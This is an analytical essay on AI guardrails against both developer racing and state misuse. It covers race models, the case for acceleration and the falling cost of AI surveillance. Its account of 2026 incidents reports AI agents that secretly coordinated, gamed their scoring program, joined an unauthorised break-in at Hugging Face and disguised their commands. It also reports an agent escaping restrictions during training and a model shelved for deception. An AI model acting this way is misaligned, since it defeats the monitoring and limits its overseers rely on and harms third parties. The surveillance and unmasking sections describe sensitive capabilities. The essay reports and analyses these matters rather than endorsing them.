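# AI guardrails between unregulated acceleration and state misuse

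## The argument for limits on both AI developers and governments

AI guardrails are rules, institutions or technical features that limit what someone may do with artificial intelligence, with some means of enforcement. Most public debate about them concerns the companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Some people want rules on how those companies test and release their models. Others favour acceleration, which means developing AI as fast as possible with few or no AI-specific rules.

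People who worry about both unregulated AI acceleration and state misuse want guardrails on developers and governments. State misuse means a government's use of AI to escape legal limits, repress people or entrench itself in power. A government strong enough to restrain an AI company is usually strong enough to misuse AI in these ways.

### The premises

In steps, the argument looks like this:

1. Unchecked competition between AI developers can cause catastrophic harm. A company that stops to test its model loses ground to one that does not, so all of them have a reason to cut corners.
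2. A state can turn the same technology against its own people.
3. Nobody can count on developers or governments to limit themselves, because each would have to give up power or money that it wants to keep.
4. Checks from outside can reduce each danger without making the other worse by as much.
5. So developers and governments both need outside checks.

Supporters usually leave the fourth step unstated, but the conclusion does not follow without it. Even if a company will not restrain itself, others may not be able to restrain it well.

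To check a developer, a country has to give some public body the power to inspect, delay or forbid a model. This is the hardest step to defend, because an official can use that power to ask for favours, such as a model that flatters the government or special access for the police. But if a legislature withholds the power for this reason, it leaves the developers to police one another.

The state can check an AI company from outside, but it is not obvious who can do the same for a government. The candidates are courts, the legislature, voters, the press, other countries and sometimes the companies that sell it AI. That role is awkward for the companies because the same government regulates them.

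### The narrow corridor

The idea that freedom lies in a narrow space between two dangers comes from *The Narrow Corridor*, a 2019 book by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, and James Robinson, a political scientist at the University of Chicago. People need a state to protect them from one another, but a state strong enough to do so can also crush them. In MIT News' *The permanent struggle for liberty*, Acemoglu says that despotism results when society is too weak, and that the state cannot protect its citizens when society is too strong. In the corridor between these outcomes, state and society are both strong enough to check each other.

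Staying in the narrow corridor between a weak state and a despotic one takes constant effort. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who says one has to run just to stay in place. Citizens with new problems ask the state to do more, and society then has to gain power of its own to keep the state in check, as a reviewer for the Cato Institute explains. China is the main example in *The Narrow Corridor* of a country where this competition between state and society ended early. The rulers who created the Qin empire built a state far stronger than the society around it, and Acemoglu thinks a despotism grows harder to undo the longer it lasts.

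Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, apply the corridor to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that performs at least as well as the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They argue that AGI could push a free society out of the corridor on either side. It could produce a "despotic Leviathan", a state that uses AI to monitor and control its citizens, or an "absent Leviathan", a state that loses its authority to people and organisations with better AI than its own.

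Proponents of these limits cite factory work as a precedent for technology shifting the balance of power. It made mass protest more likely and harder to suppress, which strengthened ordinary people against autocratic elites. Democracies then had to adapt, and did so by introducing social security and formal collective bargaining. They see AGI as a similar shock, possibly a larger one.

The slide towards despotism starts with measurement, because a government can regulate only what it can observe, and AI makes observation easier. Officials can then enforce old laws more strictly and watch parts of life that they used to ignore. Bullock and colleagues give the example of human drivers, who often roll slowly through a stop sign at an empty junction. Traffic police mostly let it go. Tesla's driving software learned the habit from human drivers. Because software makes every rolling stop visible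 to the regulator, the US road safety agency could demand perfect compliance, and in 2022 it issued a recall. Few people would mind that, but many more would mind if the state treated all of their small offences in the same way.

Automation also changes who holds power inside an agency. It can move decisions that thousands of officials used to make, each with some discretion, into one central system. Bullock and colleagues expect a very small number of people to end up making those decisions unless someone deliberately builds in other sources of input and control.

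The opposite slide happens when AI spreads faster outside government than inside it. People can use AI to build financial structures and false identities that officials cannot untangle, and the activity of billions of AI agents could overwhelm the agencies meant to track it. Hammond had described this scenario earlier, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), where a slow government keeps a few core tasks and private bodies take over the rest, including much of security and dispute resolution. He compares this to the taxi trade, writing that in about five years the taxi share of trips in markets like New York City fell from roughly 90% to 10%, and control passed from a public commission to competing private platforms with their own rating systems. Most passengers welcomed the change. The scenario is plausible because each step can benefit customers, and nobody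 has to intend the result.

Bullock and colleagues think good public administration would require a great deal of AI. The US tax service, for instance, audits many low-income claimants partly because their returns are simple enough for crude software, and a more capable system could handle the complicated returns of the rich. In a summary for ARI, an advocacy group, Bullock compares government adoption of AI to a highwire act, because a state risks being outmaneuvered by bad actors if it moves too slowly and enabling surveillance if it moves too fast.

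The paper's proposed remedies are technology that protects privacy, research that makes AI decisions explainable, regular stress tests of public institutions, and a human official who must approve any high-stakes decision. These are sensible aims, but they leave open who would impose them on an unwilling government, which is the case that matters most. The paper is also theoretical. Its argument relies on history and analogy, and it does not measure how far AI has moved any actual country.

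The corridor only partly fits the argument for guardrails. An engineered pandemic or an AI system that escapes its developer's control could strike a country even if its state and society were perfectly balanced, so the case for safety rules on developers does not depend on Acemoglu and Robinson's theory. Their theory also counts companies as part of society, but a company that controls a frontier model may resemble a rival state more than a trade union or a newspaper. Strengthening such a company is a questionable way to protect citizens from state power.

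### Who makes the argument

The argument has supporters in more than one political camp. Hammond works at a think tank that promotes innovation, and Krier works at Google DeepMind, an AI developer. Better-known advocates include two AI executives, a critic of the technology industry and a pope.

Mustafa Suleyman co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, so he has a stake in how governments treat the industry. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), he and Bhaskar fear that cheap AI and synthetic biology will let small groups cause disasters, and that some governments will respond by constantly surveilling everyone. They see a "narrow path" between the two and call for containment. *From the Page* (Suleyman, 2025), an excerpt from the book, defines containment as the ability to control, limit and if necessary close down a technology at any stage. They propose safety research, audits, export controls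 to buy time, and treaties, among other steps. They also want governments to be able to build AI themselves, and a review from NDU Press (2025) describes a stronger nation-state as central to the plan. The plan would therefore strengthen governments, even though Suleyman and Bhaskar fear that some of them will overreact.

Tristan Harris, known for his criticism of social media, gave much the same diagnosis in an April 2025 TED talk. *The Narrow Path* (Harris, 2025) contrasts "Let It Rip", which spreads AI to everyone and ends in chaos, with "Lock It Down", which confines it to a few companies or states and ends in dystopia. Harris calls for power to come with responsibility at every level, through product liability for AI, limits on manipulative AI companions for children, protection for whistleblowers and a global campaign against pervasive surveillance.

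Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. He spoke about the subject again on 30 October 2026, at a Vatican gathering of AI researchers. He fears that people will let machines make choices for which a human being should answer. According to InfoVaticana's *León XIV advierte sobre la inteligencia artificial* (2026), he warned against giving AI systems rights or legal personhood. Kathpress' *Leo XIV. drängt auf internationale Regeln für Künstliche Intelligenz* reports that he wants international oversight, clear lines of responsibility and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

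In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns that a government or a company could use AI to seize power. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest threat, followed by democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries with large datacenters, and AI companies, including his own. He asks for "accountability, norms, and guardrails for everyone", and would have democracies use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. Anthropic builds frontier models and has supplied them to US defence and intelligence agencies, so any rule on AI developers or on governments' use of AI would affect his business. Sceptics will notice that he ranks his own industry last, and that his first remedy, a stop to chip sales to China, would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

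The agreement among such different people is weaker evidence than it appears, because they did not reach it separately. Harris provided a blurb for Suleyman's book, and both men use the same phrase for the way out. Harris's talk also borrows Amodei's image of a "country of geniuses" in a datacenter. They also agree less on particulars. Leo XIV wants to ban lethal autonomous weapons, while Amodei urges great caution with fully autonomous ones but thinks democracies have legitimate uses for them.

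### Kinds of guardrail and who can enforce them

At the October meeting, Leo XIV said the "most urgent" challenge was finding international institutions that will put ethical principles into practice (Associated Press, 2026, *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework*). Such institutions would close the gap between a guideline, which only states a norm, and a guardrail, which someone can enforce. Guardrails differ a good deal in who enforces them, depending on whom they restrain.

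| Kind of limit | Who can enforce it against a developer | Who can enforce it against a government |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline | Nobody, though critics can complain | Nobody, though voters can complain |
| Voluntary commitment | The company's own board and managers | The government itself, until it changes its mind |
| Contract | The customer, who can sue or leave | The supplier, who can sue or withdraw the service |
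| Law | Regulators, prosecutors and courts | Courts, the legislature and independent inspectors |
| Limit built into a model | Nobody outside the company, since the developer controls the training | The developer, through a model that refuses the order, unless officials can retrain or replace it |

Companies can make voluntary commitments quickly and easily, and Amodei thinks every company should. He suggests, for example, that AI companies promise not to stockpile military hardware or use their products for propaganda in their own favour. But a company can drop such a promise, most likely when a competitor is pulling ahead. A public promise is close to being a guardrail, but it remains a guideline unless someone inside the company has the authority to hold managers to it.

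The parties to a contract can enforce its terms, but it binds only them, so a government that dislikes one supplier's terms can look for another supplier.

Laws bind everyone in a country, including firms that think the danger is imaginary. Amodei argues that they should therefore be simple and light, since they can destroy economic value and coerce people who may turn out to be right. A law restrains a government only if officials obey the courts and the law covers the agencies in question. Many laws contain a national-security exemption for military or intelligence uses.

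Unlike the other limits, a limit built into the model acts at the moment of use. A law-following AI, one designed to refuse illegal orders even from officials, can refuse without waiting for a judge to rule. But it does not restrain the developer, who can train the model to stop refusing. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run its trained parameters, anyone with the skill to retrain it can do the same.

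### The disputed premises

Supporters of acceleration reject the premise about competition or argue that delay would do more harm than good. Even Amodei accepts that AI may advance more slowly than he expects and that some of the risks may never appear, so he asks for limited rules now and stricter ones only if the evidence becomes stronger.

Hardly anyone denies that a state could use AI against its own people. The disagreement is over whether a democracy's existing laws already prevent it. In the United States, some people think the Fourth Amendment's restrictions on searches are enough. Amodei argues that they would probably not stop the government from recording every conversation on a public street, which used to be harmless because nobody could have sorted through the recordings.

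The claim that neither side will limit itself treats companies and governments as equals. Many people object to this because voters can dismiss an elected government but not a chief executive. They think the elected government should decide how the state uses AI, and that a company oversteps when it sets limits on that use. Supporters of limits on both reply that AI tools need very few people to operate them, so a government could get around the safeguards that have kept its army and intelligence services from being used against its own citizens.

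Most doubts about the argument concern its unstated premise that outside checks would work. Suleyman and Bhaskar themselves call their first chapter "Containment Is Not Possible". In *AI's Wave*, a 2024 review of their book, Mitcham and Fuchs find many of its proposals naive and ask whether any nation or international body could detect and stop dangerous AI projects. A reviewer of *The Narrow Corridor* in *Catalyst* thinks the corridor is unsustainable because citizens would have to keep pace with a growing state forever.

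Acemoglu himself raises what may be the most awkward doubt for people who draft guardrails. He told MIT News that democracy and liberty "don't originate from checks and balances or from clever institutional design" but from people who organise and defend their own freedoms. His example is the US Constitution, which is famous for its design but left the federal state unable to protect slaves and, later, Black citizens from violence and domination. Their rights grew after the Civil War and again with the civil rights movement, when enough people forced the change.

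## Competition between developers and the case for acceleration

A simple mathematical model shows how competition could lead AI developers to take fewer safety precautions, and events in the summer and autumn of 2026 partly test whether it does.

### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, set at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses only its level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.

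The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team does not care who wins when *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose developer A has a capability of 0.8, developer B has 0.5, both know this, and enmity is 1. If A took every precaution, its score would be −0.2, and B could win with any safety level below 0.7. B would take that chance, because a win by A is worth nothing to it. A therefore has to cut its safety to 0.3, which raises its score to 0.5. B could now match A only by dropping every precaution, which would make disaster certain, so it has nothing to gain by trying. A wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. If both developers had taken every precaution, A would still have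 won, with no risk of disaster.

Less enmity makes the race safer. If *e* is 0.5, A can stop cutting its safety at 0.6. B would then have to cut its own safety to just under 0.3 to win, and winning that way is worth slightly less to B than letting A win, which is worth 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. In general, the leader's safety equals the gap in capability divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A narrow gap is therefore dangerous. If A is only 0.1 ahead and enmity is back at 1, the risk is 90%.

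These calculations assume that both developers know their own and each other's capability. Armstrong and colleagues also analyze the cases where each team knows only its own capability and where no team knows any capability, even its own. In the last case, a team that lowers its safety *s* by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But with *n* teams, in the one case in *n* where it would have won anyway, it adds ε to its risk. It stops lowering its safety when the expected gain equals the expected loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*).

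Their formulas give these chances of disaster, averaged over all the capabilities that the teams might have:

| Teams | Enmity | Maximum capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

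The last row doubles the range of capability, so that skill counts for more and skimping on safety for less, and the risk falls.

Extra teams usually make a race to develop AI more dangerous. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take safety risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against a larger field. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging developers to merge, and a newer model by Bueno de Mesquita and others also finds that a fragmented industry puts more of its resources into speed. But mergers would leave a few very powerful companies, and a government could control the technology by controlling only those few. This would increase the danger that somebody uses AI to dominate everyone else.

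In this model, the race is safest when no team knows its own progress or anyone else's, which is a difficulty for people who want developers to publish what their models can do. However, the teams have no way to make a deal and check that the others keep it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to approach a danger threshold, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. Presumably a firm is less willing to hold back when it cannot see whether its rival is doing the same. Openness could therefore make an unrestrained race more dangerous but an agreement to slow down easier to keep.

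These percentages are not forecasts. Nobody has measured the enmity between AI companies, and the model assumes that one winner takes everything and that each team knows how much risk it is running. The teams in the model do not always race. If A leads by 0.3 and enmity is 0.3 or less, A takes every precaution and B lets it win. People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, which would mean that each side does better by racing whatever the other side does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also disputes that description, arguing that racing raises the risk of catastrophe for the racer too and makes its opponents more likely to race.

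### The case for acceleration

The best-known statement of the case for acceleration is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published in October 2023. His firm invests in AI companies, so he too has a stake in the outcome. He writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calls deaths that a delayed AI could have prevented a form of murder.

Accelerationists have a serious argument behind their rhetoric. If AI would find a treatment that saves 10,000 lives a year, a six-month delay would kill about 5,000 people. Their families would never know that a rule was responsible, so nobody would protest, but an official who approves a harmful model can expect public fury. Officials therefore have an incentive to be more cautious than they themselves think is right. Andreessen's example is nuclear power. He thinks it was stifled in the West by the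 precautionary principle, the idea that a new technology should wait until someone shows it is safe. The example is a good one because coal pollution has killed far more people than reactor accidents.

Accelerationists also doubt that regulators can know enough to regulate AI well. Andreessen draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that knowledge of what people want and what works is scattered among millions of buyers and sellers, and that no central body can collect it. An AI regulator would have to decide in advance which models are dangerous, even though their developers are regularly surprised by what they can do. It would probably write rules based on current methods and keep defending those rules after the methods had changed.

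The rules would also favour companies that are already large. A test that costs $10 million can bankrupt a start-up but is a minor expense for a company with billions in revenue. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen compares the campaign for AI rules with Prohibition, which Baptists supported out of conviction and bootleggers supported because it made them rich. He thinks the heads of big AI companies who ask for regulation are like the bootleggers because they stand to profit from it.

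Finally, accelerationists distrust central power, because an agency that can stop a dangerous model can also stop one that the president dislikes. They would rather spread AI among as many people and firms as possible, so that nobody can monopolise it. People who fear state misuse share this distrust, which is why some of them find accelerationists more persuasive than safety advocates.

Advocates of acceleration also have answers to the race model. A company that releases a dangerous product can expect lawsuits and lost customers, so it already has a financial reason to be careful. Coming first may also be worth less than the model implies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that open-weight models are closing the gap with the leading companies, and a lead of only a few months hardly justifies risking disaster. In the race model,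 however, a closer race is riskier. Advances in AI can also improve safety. OpenAI expects its models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models.

President Trump holds much of this position, though he has wavered. On 14 September 2026 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". David Sacks, a technology investor who advises him, dismissed Amodei's November plan for a law on frontier developers as "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg*, an Axios report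 from December. Neither man goes as far as the manifesto. Trump objects mainly to heavy rules and to falling behind China, while Sacks objects mainly to who is asking for the rules.

Accelerationists are right that delaying AI can lead to deaths, but nobody has the numbers needed to tell whether a delay would prevent more deaths than it causes. If a six-month delay leads to 5,000 deaths but lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people by one in 10,000, it prevents 10,000 deaths on average. If it lowers the chance by only one in a million, it prevents 100, and the accelerationists are right to oppose it. Uncertainty about what a model will do is not a clear reason to move faster either. When neither the regulator nor the developer can predict this, releasing the model is also a decision made without knowledge, and it is harder to reverse than a delay. The complaint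 about start-ups is a good reason to exempt small developers, but it does not show that the largest ones should have no rules.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. METR, an independent evaluator, sent three people to OpenAI's offices for six days in all to find out what the agents had done.

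OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on a shared message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Many had received tasks that were impossible by mistake, so they formed teams to look for ways to fool the program that scored their work. About 700 later joined the attack on Hugging Face, even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. They seem to have wanted mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR assessed, agents had disguised some of the commands they ran.

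METR took no fee, but it accepted free access to OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for its experiments. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, and METR writes that OpenAI removed nothing important beyond what the report notes. The investigators had to rely on AI agents to read most of the material, and they say these agents are often unreliable. The totals are therefore estimates, but there is no serious doubt that the attack happened and was large.

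It is much less clear that competition caused the attack. METR studied what the agents did and thought, but not why OpenAI had left the gaps they used. OpenAI partly explained this on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. After the attack it extended the monitoring, which takes computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. It also tightened security, with "great cost and delays to frontier research".

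These costs support one assumption of the race model, that safety slows a developer down. OpenAI made many of the changes within weeks, which suggests it could have made them earlier. But it may have misjudged its agents, and a company with no competitors could have made the same mistake or skipped the same monitoring to save money.

The race model by Armstrong and colleagues also places the disaster at the end of the race, when the winner's AI is complete, whereas OpenAI's agents carried out the break-in during a test. One of the AI models involved was internal, so a law that applied only when a company released a model might not have covered it.

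### The employees' letter

OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July. A week later, employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), it had 1,134 signatories on the first day, all from companies building frontier models. Amodei was among them. By the next day there were more than 1,200, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

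The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case it becomes necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. Axios reported that they went to the government because no company could slow down alone under what they called "intense competitive pressure". OpenAI endorsed the letter, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company had helped shape the wording. In its statement, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI placed the need to pace development "at some point in the future".

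The letter is good evidence that people inside the companies feel the pressure, especially since many of them stood to lose money from a slowdown. It is weaker evidence that the pressure leaves the companies no choice. The belief that competitors forced their decisions is convenient for executives, and a rule that slowed everyone equally would preserve the leading companies' lead. OpenAI itself tested the claim that companies have no choice over the following two months.

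### OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model

Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models on research computers where the models could execute code or use internet-connected tools, then let projects resume case by case. On 7 August it announced that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed work on Astra, as its *Preparedness Framework* required. The framework calls for safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, whether or not the company plans to release it. By 18 August OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

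A second halt followed in September. On the 20th, an agent in training got past OpenAI's restrictions and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. OpenAI stopped that training run and later paused all training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It announced the wider pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites during the summer. The pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that the company expects to have to "hit pause" again.

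On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and had gone beyond its instructions without checking back.

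A leading company slowed down several times at its own expense, though no law required it to and its rivals carried on. This contradicts the strong version of the race claim, that competition prevents any developer from stopping alone. Accelerationists can fairly cite it as an example of a developer responding to danger faster than a legislature would have.

The delays are less convincing as evidence that companies can be left to themselves, because they were short. A company that can accept a delay of a few weeks may not be able to accept one of a year. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, about five weeks after it announced the slowdown, and it released two more models, Sol and Luna, later that month (Gangwar 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*). GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the shelved model, came out in November.

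OpenAI also faced pressures other than its own concern about safety. Its agents' behavior had embarrassed it publicly, and lawmakers wanted AI companies to slow down. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet Trump in Washington. OpenAI was also short of computing power and had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro subscription. A pause in training may have hurt it less than usual because its customers could use the spare capacity.

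Altman's actions suggest he did not think slowing down alone would be easy. At a staff meeting in September, he discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies, as Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. OpenAI has since promised to develop voluntary standards with other frontier companies "with or without government support".

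Such standards would have the same weakness as any voluntary commitment. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice, subject to oversight by a committee of the board. The leaders who decide whether to delay a model therefore also answer for the lost revenue. They chose caution in 2026, but nobody outside the company could have forced them to.

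### Separating competition from other causes

Measuring the effect of competition requires comparing developers under more and less of it. The events of 2026 mostly concern one company, so they do not allow this comparison, but an experiment can make it. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants raced an opponent and chose between safe development and faster, unsafe development. Their choices depended on their taste for risk, the opponent's previous choice, and who was ahead. Players who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option.

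A game is much simpler than a company with thousands of employees and a reputation to protect. Still, the result suggests that OpenAI, as one of the leaders, was the wrong place to look for the worst effects of competition. Its restraint is poor evidence of what a developer in fifth place would do with a model that might let it catch up.

Developers also have reasons to hurry besides competition. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* attributes the pressure to race partly to the contest for the prize and partly to a preference for rewards now over rewards later. The third source of pressure is that a developer bears only some of the harm from a disaster. The last two would apply even to a monopolist, which would still be impatient for its profits and would leave the public to bear most of the damage if its AI went wrong. Merging the developers, or getting them to agree on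 a slower pace, would address the contest but leave a reason to regulate whoever remained.

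## How AI makes surveillance and repression cheaper

To stop its opponents, a government has to collect information about people, link it to names, work out what it means, predict who will cause trouble, and act against them. Machines took over much of the collecting decades ago, but the other steps needed many people, which limited how many citizens a government could watch closely.

### From a recording to an arrest

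AI changes data collection less than it changes other parts of surveillance. Companies already collect records from phones, payment cards and number-plate readers for ordinary commercial reasons, and governments can demand or buy those records. According to Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026), China has over 600 million surveillance cameras. In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, Ball (2026) describes US federal agencies buying personal data in bulk, as gaps in privacy law allow.

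A record becomes much more useful once someone knows whose it is. In one of Ball's examples, a person logs in to a delivery service once with an anonymous social media account, which ties the account to a real name and perhaps a home address. A detective could always make that connection for one suspect, but software can make it for every account that praised a protest. If people leave no such trail, a language model can look for clues in their writing. Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), a blog post of an OpenAI employee's personal views, cites work by Lermen and colleagues showing that language models can unmask anonymous people on a large scale.

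Governments used to lack the staff for the next step, interpreting the data. Ball worked on the Guardian's reporting of the documents that Edward Snowden leaked from the National Security Agency (NSA) in 2013. The NSA had spent billions of dollars on mass collection and had far more data than it could analyse. When Congress asked for results, the agency could point only to a donation of $8,500 to a Somali terrorist group. Similarly, nobody watches most of what London's cameras record.

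Older software could search this material for keywords, but it could not tell a threat from a joke, which a language model often can do. Schneier on Security's *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying* (2023) gives examples of what an official could ask a model to find, such as everyone planning to attend a protest. To find a group's leaders, the official could ask who gives similar instructions to several people and who those people pass them on to.

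Prediction extends surveillance to things people have not yet done or said. A secret policeman used to make such predictions about a few hundred suspects, using their files. Amodei fears that a powerful AI could make them about a whole population and list everyone who disagrees with the government, "even if such disagreement isn't explicit in anything they say or do".

Arrests still take police officers, courts and prisons, but a government has cheaper ways to hurt people, such as fines and tax investigations. Windows on Theory describes a hypothetical US tax service that is staffed by AI and whose leaders order audits of their political enemies. Each AI agent would see one ordinary-looking case and might have no way of knowing why that taxpayer was chosen. Human auditors talk to each other and read the news, so they would be more likely to notice the political targeting, and some might refuse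 to carry out the audits.

### The cost of reading everything a country says

A rough calculation shows how cheap interpretation has become. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. An English token is about 0.75 words, according to Educating Silicon's *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024), so a person who speaks 16,000 words a day produces about 21,000 tokens. If all 330 million people in the United States talked that much, they would produce:

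330 million × 21,000 ≈ 7 trillion tokens a day

At $0.10 per million tokens, a model could read all of this for about $0.7 million a day, or $250 million a year, which is less than 80 cents per person.

The price is realistic for a small model. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (March 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used the same figure for open-weight models that handle images as well as text. A large state could probably find the computing power too. By May 2026 Google alone was processing about 107 trillion tokens a day, roughly 15 times as many as this would require.

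No government could do the same with human listeners. Saying 16,000 words at 150 words a minute takes about an hour and three quarters, so listening to everyone would take more than 70 million people working eight hours a day, seven days a week.

However, this sum covers only the cost of reading. It excludes recording, transcription, storage, the staff who would check the results, and the model's output, which usually costs more per token than its input. It also assumes that the model reads each day's speech once and has no earlier information about the speaker. "See you at the usual place" means little to a reader who does not know the place. If the model also reread each person's previous 30 days every day, the bill would be 31 times as high.

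Video costs even more. Patel assumes that the United States has 100 million cameras and that a model processes one frame from each every ten seconds, at 1,000 tokens per frame.

| Task | Tokens a day | Cost a year at $0.10 per million |
|---|---|---|
| Read everything 330 million people say | 7 trillion | $250 million |
| Read it together with each person's previous 30 days | 215 trillion | $7.8 billion |
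| Look at 100 million cameras every ten seconds | 864 trillion | $32 billion |

The US government could afford any of these. Patel also expects the price of a given level of AI ability to keep falling tenfold each year, which would bring the cost of analyzing the camera footage down to about $300 million after two years. Even if prices stopped falling, an agency could avoid most of the cost by using simpler software to discard frames in which nothing happens.

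The harder problem is hearing the conversations at all, because most people talk in kitchens, cars and offices where the state has no microphone. The state could take over devices people already own. Smart speakers constantly listen for their wake word, and according to Schneier on Security, the only missing step is to save the audio.

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had to rely on people. By 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time staff, roughly one for every 180 inhabitants. Another 1% of the population served as informants, according to Windows on Theory. A proportionally sized force in the United States today would have about 1.8 million staff and 3.3 million informants. At $100,000 each, the staff alone would cost $180 billion a year, about 700 times the cost of having a model read everyone's speech.

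That comparison is somewhat unfair, because Stasi officers also recruited, interrogated and arrested people. Its informants could ask their friends questions, which a microphone cannot do. But employing so many people was a risk to the regime, since any of them might leak secrets or disobey. The Soviet KGB purged its ranks several times to keep them loyal.

### Legibility and perfect enforcement

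The political scientist James C. Scott popularised the term "legibility" for how much a state can see of what its society does. Birth and death registers make a society more legible, as do the financial reports that companies have to file.

States tend to grow when monitoring becomes easier. In his essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond cites a study of the US federal bureaucracy between 1817 and 1905 by the economists Mastrorocco and Teso. Railways and the telegraph reached different parts of the country at different times, so the economists could compare places with and without these connections. They found that the bureaucracy grew as politicians became able to monitor distant officials. This is only a partial precedent for AI, because the telegraph helped the government watch its own employees, not the public.

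Bullock and colleagues use the term "perfect enforcement" for the extreme case, in which monitoring is so cheap that even minor offences always bring a penalty. Tesla's recall over rolling stops was an early example. Schneier on Security compares such systems to speed cameras that could enforce any rule and would fine people immediately.

There are reasons to object to punishing every violation of a law, even though laws need some enforcement to have much effect. Legislators wrote many rules expecting the police to use some judgement. People also find out that a law is bad partly by breaking it. Gay couples lived together for decades in countries that banned homosexuality, and public opinion changed partly because other people got to know them. That change would have been much less likely if the police had caught every couple immediately.

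Bullock and colleagues also see a benefit in automatic enforcement, which would make bad laws so annoying that legislatures would have to fix them. This could well work for traffic rules in a democracy, but it would not help people whose government wants to keep the bad law.

Citizens can respond by making themselves harder for the state to monitor, in what Bullock and colleagues call a "legibility arms race". For instance, electronic payments helped India's government suppress black markets, but cryptocurrencies then gave people new ways to launder money. Patel doubts the race will be even, because he thinks AI amplifies the power everyone already has, and the state starts with a monopoly on violence.

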